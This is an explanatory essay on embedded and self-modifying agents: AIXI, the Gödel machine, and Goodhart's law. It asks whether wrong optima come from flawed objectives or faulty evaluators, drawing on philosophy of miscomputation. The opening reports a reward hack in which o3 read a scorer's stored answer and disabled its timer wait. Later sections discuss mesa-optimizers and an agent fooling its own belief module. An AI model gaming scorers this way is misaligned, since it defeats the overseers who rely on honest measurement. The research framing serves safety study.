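# Wrong optima in self-modifying embedded agents: flawed objective or flawed implementation?

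## Agents that are part of their environment, and the Gödel machine

An embedded agent is a decision-making system that runs on physical hardware inside the world it acts on, such as a robot or a chess program on a laptop. Most of the mathematics of rational choice instead assumes an agent that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. When an embedded agent is built to maximise a score, the machinery that computes the score is also part of the physical world, so it can break, and the agent's own actions can change it. Such an agent may settle on a *wrong optimum*, a state or plan that gets the highest score although the designers would reject it. The explanation may be a flawed objective (the designers wrote down something other than what they want) or a flawed implementation (they wrote down the right thing, but the built agent computes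 or pursues something else).

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a clear case. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a short program for a graphics processor. A scoring program ran the kernel, compared its output with a known correct answer and timed it. The kernel o3 wrote searched the running scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that instead of doing the computation itself. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. The scorer therefore recorded the kernel as correct and almost infinitely fast.

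It is unclear whether the objective or the implementation is to blame here. The intent behind the task was reasonable, and so was the scoring rule as most people would write it: correct output in little time. But nobody had specified that the kernel must do the computation itself, which looks like a gap in the objective. The kernel could also reach the parts of the scorer that did the measuring, which looks like a flaw in the implementation. METR complicates the question further by noting in a footnote that o3 receives no reward for its score on such a test. METR used the score to measure success, and it treats the cheating as a habit that o3 probably picked up in training, where high scores did bring reward.

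### Utility functions, policies and search

A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome or history, with higher numbers for preferred ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines the related terms in the usual way. The agent and environment take turns, with the agent performing an action and the environment returning a *percept*, which is whatever the agent observes. The *history* is the record of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history. A *belief* gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken.

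In their model each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less: the utility of the step after next shrinks by a factor γ twice, and so on. With γ = 0.9 the total over an endless future cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. Since the agent does not know what will happen, it ranks actions by *expected utility*, the average over possible futures weighted by its belief. For a history $h$, an action $a$ and the percept $e$ that follows, the value of the action is

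$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae)+\gamma\,V(hae)\,\big],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the coming step and $V$ is the expected utility of everything after it. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest $Q$. Mathematicians write this choice as "arg max", the argument that maximises a function.

A toy example shows how much this depends on the agent's beliefs. A delivery robot can take a short road, worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, or a long road worth 0.7 for certain. If the robot believes the short road has a 0.75 chance of being open, it takes that road because the expected value is 0.75. If the real chance is 0.5, the robot has picked the worse road even though its utility function has no flaw.

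Reinforcement learning is a special case in which each percept includes a number, the reward, and the utility of a step is the most recent reward.

Outside toy examples, no machine can list and compare every plan, so it has to search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind of search with a problem about graphs (dots joined by lines). The aim is to join 50 dots with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The search starts from a random graph, adds or removes one line at a time, keeps a change if it raises the score, and stops when no single change would. The result is a local optimum, meaning that no graph one change away scores higher, though a very different graph may. A global optimum has the highest score of all.

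The system they study, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, searches among programs instead of graphs. A language model rewrites the better programs of the current generation, and an *evaluator*, the part of an agent or search that scores outcomes or plans, scores the new ones. In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator is a fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, that runs each candidate and returns a number. The user can also give the language model advice, but the evaluator's scores determine which programs become parents of the next generation. Any optimum the search reports is therefore an optimum of that code, run on that computer. If the code has a loophole that scores well, the search treats programs that exploit it like any other high-scoring programs.

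### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The best-known formal picture of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI has unlimited computation and starts with no knowledge of which environment it faces. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use it as their main example of what they call a *dualistic* agent, one modelled as standing outside its environment. At step $k$, with the last step at $m$, AIXI chooses

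$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that serves as one hypothesis about the environment. A universal computer $U$ runs it on the actions $a$ and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum runs over every program that produces a given sequence of observations and rewards, and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple environments get most of the weight. The square bracket contains the total reward from now to the end. At each future step, the alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might return and select the best action in reply. The arg max on the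 far left gives the action to take now.

Demski and Garrabrant note that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all programs, so no hypothesis can contain AIXI. The additions and maximisations in its formula therefore do not happen in any world it considers, and no action there can disturb them.

This restricts what can go wrong. The rewards may be badly chosen, AIXI may find a way to control whatever sends them, and a poor initial weighting of hypotheses can mislead it for a long time. But in the model, an overheating chip cannot make AIXI add up rewards incorrectly, and AIXI cannot edit its own arg max. Asking whether an evaluator malfunctioned requires a model in which the evaluator is physically implemented.

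### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game that it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging atom, because nothing in the game can alter his brain.

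Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve, with no clear boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She can reason about and improve herself. She is made of the same kinds of parts as the rest of the environment, so anything that can happen to a rock or a circuit board can happen to her. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four traits separately, because they are closely connected. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to rearrange.

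They derive four research problems from the contrast. Decision theory, in their sense, concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world. Embedded world-models are about how a small agent can represent a large world that includes it. Robust delegation is about building a more capable successor that still serves the original goals, and subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. The last two bear most directly on wrong optima, because both concern the gap between a goal and the machinery meant to pursue it.

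Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals the same over time. They see the idea that delegation requires two agents, a maker and its creation, as a leftover of dualism. On this view, *self-modification* is delegation too. The term covers any action that changes the agent's own future policy, utility function, beliefs or hardware, deliberately or not. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer as an example.

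The maker must specify the agent's goal in some definite form, and strong optimisation magnifies small errors in that form. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

- In the *regressional* form the measure is merely noisy. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some ability, but less than the general correlation promised.
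- In the *extremal* form the measure and the goal agree over the ordinary range of cases and part ways at the far end, where a strong optimiser goes and a weak one never does.
- In the *causal* form the measure and the goal merely occur together, so forcing one does nothing for the other. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- In the *adversarial* form some other agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

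The extremal form is the most worrying of these for a designer who relies on tests, because no problem appears under weak optimisation. The sharp change happens only when the agent becomes capable enough to reach the odd region.

Subsystem alignment is the same problem inside a single agent. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with two parts. One forms accurate beliefs, and the other acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much stronger than the believing part, the easiest way for it to get a good report may be to fool the believing part. They concede that the sketch is unrealistic, since few designers would give two subsystems separate goals, but search can produce a subsystem with its own goal without anyone designing it. A search through a rich enough space of programs may return a program that also searches, and whose own objective matched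 the original on the cases tested but may differ elsewhere. They call this program a *mesa-optimizer* and the original process the *base optimizer*, and point out that this creates two chances for misalignment instead of one.

Engineers now routinely use search to find other search procedures. AlphaEvolve's standard mode does this deliberately. Georgiev and colleagues explain that it evolves search heuristics, gives each one a fixed time budget (100 seconds, for example), and scores it by the best object it finds. These heuristics are narrow, and nothing suggests that they have aims in the sense that worries Demski and Garrabrant. The structure is still the same, because an inner process is selected only for doing well on an outer score.

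Demski and Garrabrant call their work an informal survey and prove little in it. They argue that nobody yet understands how Emmy works as well as people understand how Alexei works, but they don't claim that any of their puzzles leads directly to a particular disaster. The Gödel machine, a much older design, does come with a theorem about self-modification, which shows how much a proof can guarantee about an agent that can rewrite every part of its own program.

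### How the Gödel machine works

The Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referring formulas inspired it. It is a halfway case in the terms of the last section. The machine reasons about its own hardware and code, as Emmy would, but it has one variable for inputs and another for outputs, and the mathematics represents its state separately from the environment's.

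The Gödel machine runs only once, in discrete cycles from $t=1$ to $T$. Its entire state is a bit string $s$, parts of which hold the clock, the latest input, the latest output, and the program $p$. The initial program has two parts that run in parallel. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary problem solver, even a poor one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm is enough. The other part searches for proofs.

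The designers also supply a utility function. Schmidhuber's typical example is the expected sum of rewards from the present to the end of the machine's life:

$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right]$$

Here $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward that arrives as input at time $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the unknown probability distribution that governs the environment. Other choices are possible, such as using the worst case instead of the average. Because the sum covers the machine's remaining life, it reflects any reward the machine forgoes by using cycles to search for proofs.

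The machine needs premises to prove anything about itself, and its initial program contains them as axioms. The hardware axioms describe how the state changes from one cycle to the next. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer of a 64-bit machine (the register that marks the current place in the program) goes up by one each cycle unless a certain bit signals a jump. Reward axioms give the cost of each operation and the value of certain inputs; in his example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of storage both read 1. Environment axioms describe what the designers know about how the world will respond, which may range from very little (the environment follows some computable distribution) to everything (it is fully predictable). Other axioms cover the initial contents of storage and ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability, and the utility axioms define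 $u$.

A program can contain a full description of itself without being circular, because it can include a routine that prints the whole program. The Gödel machine can use the same technique to access its own code.

The proof searcher runs *proof techniques*, small programs that output proofs. They can build a proof only with a short list of special instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. No instruction permits an invalid step, so the machine never has to check a finished proof for mistakes. One unusual instruction reads a stretch of the machine's own storage and adds a theorem stating what it found and when. This is useful because, as Schmidhuber remarks, running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn what it outputs.

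The search follows a fixed schedule. Every technique starts with a probability, usually higher for shorter programs. In phase $i$ the searcher runs each technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$, for $2^i$ times that probability steps. In phase 10, a technique with probability 1/4 gets 256 steps and one with probability 1/1024 gets a single step. If some technique would find a proof quickly, this schedule takes at most a constant multiple of that technique's time to find one. The constant does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous. Schmidhuber puts such constants typically far above $10^{1000}$ for earlier searchers of this family.

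The searcher is looking for one particular kind of statement, the *target theorem*. While it works, it keeps a candidate rewrite in a variable called *switchprog*. The target theorem compares two futures that differ in a single bit:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),Env(t_1)\big]$$

On the left, the switch bit is 1 at time $t_1$ and the machine hands control to the candidate. On the right, the bit stays 0 and the present program keeps running, including its search for other candidates. The inequality means that switching now is worth more than continuing to search.

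When a proof ends in such a statement, a checking routine first makes sure that there is still time before $t_1$, because checking and switching take cycles and the proof is about a definite moment. Then it sets the bit to 1, waits for the clock to pass $t_1$, and starts the candidate. The candidate may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher, except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. Schmidhuber repeats in his later survey, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), that even a rewrite that destroys the searcher can be globally optimal by the utility function.

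A rewrite can be as small as changing how the machine divides time between its two halves or speeding up one subroutine. It can also be drastic. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years that proves it worthwhile to spend the first ten building faster hardware. The machine does not have to work out exact utilities to justify a rewrite. It only has to prove that making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it, as when a quick change doubles the speed of a subroutine that will run for a century.

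The Gödel machine takes the first rewrite that passes, but Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that this rule is not greedy. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of continuing to search, which takes into account every rewrite the searcher would find later and the delay in finding it. A rewrite whose value exceeds the right-hand side is therefore worth more than waiting for a better one.

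Suppose the searcher has found a candidate A that would yield 100 units of utility over the rest of the machine's life. If the search continued, it would soon find a better candidate B that would yield 150, and waiting for B would lose 10 units. Continuing is therefore worth 140, so the claim that switching to A beats continuing is false. A searcher that reasons from true axioms cannot prove this claim, so the machine does not switch to A. If B would take so long to find that only 60 units would remain by then, switching to A would be better, and the machine would switch as soon as it found the proof.

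The same reasoning applies to later changes. The value of switching to a new program depends on everything that program will do, including further rewrites, so a proof that the switch is good already accounts for how the successor will modify itself. Schmidhuber describes this as a collapse of all meta-levels into one. The machine doesn't need a separate machine to supervise its improvements.

A rewrite that the Gödel machine accepts is "globally optimal" only in the sense that, given the machine's axioms, it is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would come up with. It need not be the best possible program. Gödel's results guarantee that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore even a large improvement if it cannot prove that the change is worthwhile. With limited time, it must also ignore improvements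 whose proofs are too long. Schmidhuber defends the machine by saying that humans are no better placed. That is fair with respect to proof, but human engineers routinely install changes that they have only tested. Practical systems that borrow the Gödel machine's name do the same. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that these systems have replaced the proof with statistical estimates or benchmark scores.

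### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem applies to "any formalizable utility function", including one that expresses the designers' wishes badly. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb", because the best course is to repeat one pleasure-producing action as fast as possible, forever. A Gödel machine in that position may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because thinking only slows it down. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting. A designer who had hoped for a working scientist would judge the result more harshly, but the machine has met the theorem's standard, since it proved that repeating the action was best and acted on the proof. Any fault therefore lies in the objective.

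The Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. This requirement protects the function the designers installed, but it doesn't check whether that function was the right one.

The other large assumption is that the hardware axioms are true of the actual machine. Schmidhuber formally assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. This is a weaker assumption, because consistent axioms can describe a different computer. Valid proofs from those axioms can then reach false conclusions about the actual machine. As a result, the machine can find a target theorem, pass every check, and carry out a rewrite that lowers the utility it was meant to raise.

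The two-bit reward axiom shows how easily this can happen. Schmidhuber introduces it by assuming that those bits can change only through external inputs, which is an empirical claim about a real memory chip. If a fault sets both bits to 1, the axiom still adds 3 to the total, although nothing good has happened outside. And if the hardware axioms leave out the protection and allow programs to write to those bits, there is a short proof that a rewrite holding them at 1 adds 3 every cycle. In both cases the definition of reward is unchanged, but the physical machine fails to keep the two bits tied to the events they are supposed to register.

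The instruction that turns stored bits into theorems has a similar weakness. Schmidhuber gives a protocol for rejecting values that change while the machine is reading them, but a cell that consistently returns the same wrong value would pass, and the error would enter the proof as an axiom. The checks on inference also run on the same hardware. The instructions as written cannot insert an invalid step into a proof, but this guarantee holds on a particular chip only if the chip executes them as written.

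Schmidhuber acknowledges that any physical hardware is "error-prone" and writes that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its own computer probabilistically, as it treats the environment. Statements about the machine would then hold only with a given probability, and the expected utility of a rewrite would include the chance that the computer fails while running it. This is an improvement because a machine that models occasional memory failures can prove the value of keeping backups or running a calculation twice.

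It still needs a true description of how the hardware fails. Suppose the axioms say that bits flip rarely and independently of one another, and the chip has a design flaw that makes one sum come out wrong every time. Running the calculation twice then gives the same wrong answer twice, and the machine counts the agreement as strong evidence that the answer is right. (Whether a reasoner can consistently trust its own proofs at all is a separate difficulty, which arises even when every axiom is true.)

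## What counts as the agent's utility function

A Gödel machine has a reward rule among its axioms and a reward reading in its storage, and if its memory chip is faulty, the reading can differ from the value the rule gives. People could reasonably call either one the machine's utility function. Some of the argument about whether such a machine has the wrong goal or merely a broken part comes from using "utility function" to mean more than one thing.

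The *specification*, S, is the utility function as the designers defined it mathematically. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, including outcomes that no machine will ever score. Physical events cannot change S because it is a mathematical function.

The *implementation*, H, is the function that the physical machine actually computes when another part of the agent calls the utility function. H depends on the program code, the compiler that turned it into machine instructions, and the chip. A typing mistake in the code or a worn-out memory cell can make H differ from S.

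The *search representation*, R, is the version of the utility function that the planning or search procedure receives. In ordinary planning software, R is just a way of calling H. The search submits a candidate and gets a number back, so R and H agree automatically. In other designs they can differ. The Gödel machine's proof searcher reasons about a formula for utility in its axioms, and a planner with a slow evaluator may use a faster approximation of it.

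The fourth item, D, is what the designers want. Nobody has a formula for D, and it may have gaps or contradictions, especially if there are several designers. The definitions below require only that the designers can compare two outcomes and usually agree which is better.

An agent has a *flawed objective* when S ranks some outcomes differently from D. It has an *evaluator fault* when H returns a score that differs from S. It has a *pursuit failure* when the scores are right, but the agent's search, beliefs or model of itself keep it from acting well on them. An R that differs from a correct H also causes a pursuit failure, because H would return the right score if the search called it. A *flawed implementation* is either an evaluator fault or a pursuit failure.

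The flawed objective is defined by rankings because the utility numbers carry little meaning on their own. Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 7 changes no choice that an expected-utility maximiser makes. The rankings must cover gambles as well as certain outcomes, since two utility functions can rank all certain outcomes the same way but rank gambles differently.

### Four greenhouses

In this example, a computer runs a greenhouse and chooses between moderate and heavy watering. The designers want good tomatoes, which moderate watering would produce. The computer chooses heavy watering in every row of the table. Each pair of numbers gives the scores for moderate and heavy watering, in that order, in kilos.

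| Case | S | H | Scores the search compares | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula counts total weight, including watery fruit nobody will buy | 40, 55 | 40, 55 | 40, 55 | Flawed objective |
| The formula counts saleable weight, but in the memory cell for the heavy-watering score the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1 | 38, 20 | 38, 84 | 38, 84 | Evaluator fault |
| The formula counts saleable weight, but the computer wrongly predicts 45 saleable kilos from heavy watering | 38, 20 | 38, 20 | 38, 45 | Pursuit failure |
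| The formula counts total weight, and the same bit is stuck | 40, 55 | 40, 119 | 40, 119 | Mixed: flawed objective and evaluator fault |

In the case of the wrong prediction, the evaluator correctly gives the imagined harvest 45, and it would give the real harvest 20. The error is in the computer's model of what heavy watering does.

The mixed case is hard to diagnose by repairing one part at a time. If an engineer replaces the memory cell, the scores become 40 and 55, and heavy watering still wins. If she corrects the formula instead, they become 38 and 84, and heavy watering wins again. Neither repair alone changes the agent's choice, so she could wrongly conclude that the part she repaired had been fine.

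Two flaws can also cancel each other out. If the formula counts total weight and the stuck bit is in the cell for moderate watering, the scores are 104 and 55, and the computer makes the choice the designers want. Replacing the faulty chip would then make it choose the wrong optimum.

A fault in the evaluator may not change the choice. If the formula is correct and both scores pass through the faulty cell, they become 102 and 84, and moderate watering still scores higher. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing methods that tolerate errors, defines terms for this. It splits a computation $f$ into an earlier step $g$ and a later step $h$, and represents the specification as a set $f^*$ of acceptable input-output pairs. When a fault makes $g$ produce the value $m$ from the input $i$, the fault is an *error* if $(i,h(m))\notin f^*$ and is *masked* if $(i,h(m))\in f^*$.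 In the greenhouse, $g$ computes the scores and $h$ picks the larger one. The stuck bit makes both scores wrong, but the choice still meets the specification, so the fault is masked.

### Older ways of dividing the blame

Turing (1950) answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds. An *error of functioning* occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently than its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which by definition cannot have them. Turing thought it was only in this sense that machines never make mistakes. An *error of conclusion*, such as typing a false sentence, can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output.

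The stuck bit causes an error of functioning, and the wrong harvest prediction is an error of conclusion. The formula that counts watery fruit fits neither category well. It is an error of conclusion only if we read the machine's output as the claim "this is what the designers want", and we don't have to read it that way. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, describe errors of conclusion as failures in a program's design, but Turing uses the term more broadly. His example is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, a method he expects to go wrong occasionally even without a design flaw.

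In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished philosophical from technical failure. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. In a technical failure, according to the definition quoted in Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the code does not do what its author thinks, "though it faithfully executes as you programmed it". The stuck bit is therefore not a technical failure in this sense, because a machine with a broken memory cell is not executing its program faithfully.

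In Yudkowsky's example, a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. A very powerful AI that used the network's output as its goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Whether this is a flawed objective or an evaluator fault depends on what one takes S to be. If the designers adopted the trained network as their definition of the goal, the network is S, and S is wrong. If they wrote down "count the smiling people" as the goal and built the network to do the counting, the network is part of H, and H differs from S.

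This ambiguity is common with trained systems. Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no proper functional specification, because its function comes from training. They propose judging the training data, training program and learned model as one unit, and count mistakes in the data or training program as design errors in that unit. This gives an investigator something to examine but doesn't produce an S for the learned evaluator.

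In a 2015 research agenda, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark used two terms from engineering. *Verification* means checking that a system satisfies its formal requirements, and *validity* concerns whether a system that satisfies them may still behave in unwanted ways. The greenhouse that maximises total weight could pass verification but has a validity problem. The greenhouse with the stuck bit fails to meet its requirements, although a proof that assumed a working memory chip would not reveal this. The wrong prediction is harder to classify, because the computer satisfies its requirements if they specify only the best plan given its beliefs.

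In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, writing with DeepMind's safety team, distinguished three specifications. The *ideal* specification describes a system that does exactly what its operators wish, the *design* specification is the one engineers use to build the system, and the *revealed* specification is the one that best describes what the system does. The ideal and design specifications correspond closely to D and S. The revealed specification differs from H because an observer infers it from behaviour. Someone watching the greenhouse with the wrong prediction might infer a preference for watery tomatoes, although both S and H rank them low.

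In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a searching program that another search has produced. They also named two gaps that can open when training produces such a program. *Outer alignment* concerns the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended, which is close to the gap between S and D. *Inner alignment* concerns the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained program pursues. This second gap can open without any evaluator fault. The training scores can match S on every case that arises in training, and the search can still return a program whose objective differs from S on other cases. Relative to the training process, this is a pursuit failure, because the scores were right but the search produced an agent with a different objective.

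Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, found a similar division across several research agendas. *Value specification* concerns how to get an AI to work towards the right goals, and *reliability* concerns how to make one that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. They place reward corruption under value specification. Someone working with S and H would often put it on the other side, since a reward reading can be corrupt even when the definition of reward is right. Translating between the two pairs of terms case by case therefore requires saying where the line falls in each.

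### Levels of miscomputation

The philosophers of computing Fresco and Primiero (2013) make a finer division in *Miscomputation*, classifying errors by the level of a system's design and construction at which they arise. Their taxonomy has four kinds of error. Buda and colleagues list the levels as the functional specification (what the system should do), the design specification, the design of the algorithm, its implementation in code, and the running of the program on hardware.

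- *Mistakes* are conceptual. Somebody at one level misunderstands somebody at another, as when a system designer misreads what the architect intended. They can occur at every level above the hardware.
- *Failures* are material errors, such as a badly formulated requirement or a poor translation of the requirements into an algorithm. They can occur anywhere from the design specification down to the code.
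- *Slips* are errors in the syntax or meaning of the code itself. Modern programming tools catch many of them before the program runs.
- *Operational malfunctions* happen at run time, when the hardware fails.

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) illustrate the levels with a short program that computes factorials. The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. The program returns 1 if its input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the next smaller number. They mention an algorithm that adds where it should multiply. With that error, every copy of the program returns 7 for an input of 3 on any working computer. A correct copy running on a computer with a bad memory cell might also return 7, but other copies would still return 6.

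Floridi and colleagues conclude that an individual copy of software cannot malfunction. A copy with the addition error works correctly for a design that nobody intended, and its designers are responsible. If a copy goes wrong in a way the program does not account for, the cause is in the hardware. Both the addition error and the bad cell would make H differ from S, so both count as evaluator faults, although only the bad cell is a malfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense. Running the evaluator on a second computer can tell them apart, because a coding error repeats on every computer and a bad cell does not.

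Some philosophers object to calling the addition error a miscomputation. In their view, a mechanism that works correctly as a physical device cannot miscompute because of someone else's mistake, and only the programmer has made an error. Whatever the error is called, the program still returns 7, and a search that relied on it would still choose badly.

All of these classifications compare a machine with a standard outside it. Petricek (2015), in *Miscomputation in Software Development*, points out that the notion of malfunction depends on a specification separate from the code, and that large software systems rarely have a complete one. For much real software, S therefore has to be pieced together from documents, tests and programmers' memories.

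Buda and colleagues suggest a different test for uses that nobody foresaw. An artefact displays a *pragmatic miscomputation* only when it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids. They compare Tatsuo Horiuchi, a Japanese retiree who made admired paintings with Excel's drawing tools, with the author of the ILOVEYOU virus, who used Microsoft's macros to steal passwords. The original specifications neither provided for these uses nor explicitly excluded them. Later versions improved the drawing tools and blocked the macros. By this test, METR's scoring program did not miscompute when o3's kernel read the answer from its memory, unless a rule already prohibited that. The test sensibly avoids treating every unforeseen use as a miscomputation, but it is lenient towards designers who forget to write the rule.

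### The hardware, the designers, or neither

The greenhouse with the stuck bit has a correct S and a faulty H. People disagree about which is its utility function, and there are three main answers.

On the hardware view, the agent's utility function is H. The main argument is that H predicts what the agent does. Knowing that the scores are 38 and 84 lets us predict heavy watering, whereas the formula alone would lead us to predict moderate watering. The chip may also have left the factory with the stuck bit, in which case the greenhouse computer is correctly maximising the only function it ever had, and the engineers failed to install the one they wanted. The same reasoning applies if a powerful search finds an outcome whose description triggers a hardware fault and receives an enormous score.

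A difficulty with the hardware view is that H may not be a function of the outcome. If a memory cell flips depending on what the chip was doing a moment earlier, the same harvest may score 20 on Monday and 84 on Tuesday. Adding the machine state $m$ as a second input gives a function again, $H(x,m)$, where $x$ is the outcome. But it is strange to call this function the goal of a greenhouse, because it scores pairs of harvests and chip states rather than harvests alone.

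On the designers' view, the agent's utility function is S, and the fault is something that happens to the agent. A good argument for this view uses the machine's own scores. The greenhouse computer could be asked to score two futures, one in which a technician replaces the bad cell and one in which nobody does. If these two scores pass through healthy cells, H gives both futures the same scores as S, and the replacement scores higher because it leads to more saleable tomatoes. The faulty evaluator itself therefore ranks a future guided by S above one guided by H. The argument doesn't settle whether an agent would make the repair before acting on the faulty score.

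Some people go further and expect an intelligent enough agent to pursue D, since it could work out what its designers meant. Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, objects that these people imagine a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and corrects the programmer's errors. An AI has no such reader unless somebody builds one. Loosemore replies that somebody could, by adding a part of the program that compares the goal code with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and thought it a very good idea, but he warned that the easiest way to fulfil a preference for satisfied programmers might be to rewire their brains.

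Loosemore finds this incoherent, because an agent that has to check its plans with the programmers should do so before it touches their brains. He also argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail, and would treat the programmers' protests as evidence that it had failed. This argument is reasonable for an agent whose goal refers to the programmers' intentions, but weaker for the greenhouse computer that maximises total weight. The designers' protests are excellent evidence that they dislike watery tomatoes, but not that heavy watering reduces total weight, which is all the computer's formula measures. Its reasoning about weight contains no error for the protests to reveal. So the agent pursues D only if its designers made D, or deference to D, part of what it computes.

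The third answer is that a damaged machine may have no definite utility function. In an intact machine, a designer can identify the component that encodes the goals by how the other components use it. The prediction system supplies the outcomes it scores, and the planner uses its scores. Damage can disturb these relations until several descriptions of the machine fit equally well. The greenhouse with the stuck bit might have the right goal and a broken evaluator, an intact evaluator and an odd goal that gives 64 extra points to heavy watering, or the right goal and a false belief that heavy watering yields 84 saleable kilos. All three descriptions predict the same choice. A repair would make it clear again which component encodes the goals, but the restored goals need not match the old ones.

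Some machines might have no definite utility function even when undamaged. Loosemore contrasts a logic-based AI, in which a separate module computes expected utility, with what he calls *swarm relaxation* systems, which he says include human brains. In such a system, many small elements adjust to one another under weak constraints, and motivation arises from the same process as thought. Even if the system computed utilities, they would not play a pivotal part in what it does next. No component of such a system could be H in the simple sense that a component of the greenhouse is.

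### Kripke on malfunction

The philosopher Saul Kripke's argument against functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a running program, bears on all three answers. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the argument mainly from the transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in Austria in 1984.

A physical machine never fully matches the mathematical function people say it computes. Multiplication is defined for numbers of any size, but no machine has room for all of them. A factorial program that stores its result as a signed 64-bit integer can hold values only up to about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. It can store the factorial of 20 but not the factorial of 21, which is about 5.1 × 10¹⁹. Physical machines also make occasional errors and eventually break down.

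Many different functions therefore agree with everything a given machine will ever output. One of them, which Burgess calls *nultiplication*, gives the ordinary product for inputs below some number N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever enter a number that large into a pocket calculator, so we can't tell from any record of what it does whether it multiplies or nultiplies.

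Kripke's central point is that we can't show the calculator is a multiplier by saying it would give the true product if it never malfunctioned or ran out of room. That argument is circular, because malfunctioning means failing to do what one is supposed to do, and physics contains no facts about what an object is supposed to do. A machine malfunctions only relative to the program we consider it to implement, so the same behavior can be a malfunction if we consider the calculator a multiplier and correct if we consider it a nultiplier.

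Burgess adds that the statement needs one more element, a way of reading the physical states as steps of the program. Suppose the greenhouse computer stores its scores in seven bits and a high voltage stands for 1. The scores are then 38 and 84, and the computer picks the larger. If a high voltage stands for 0 instead, the same voltages represent 89 and 43, and the computer picks the smaller. Nothing in the circuit determines whether it maximises one function or minimises another.

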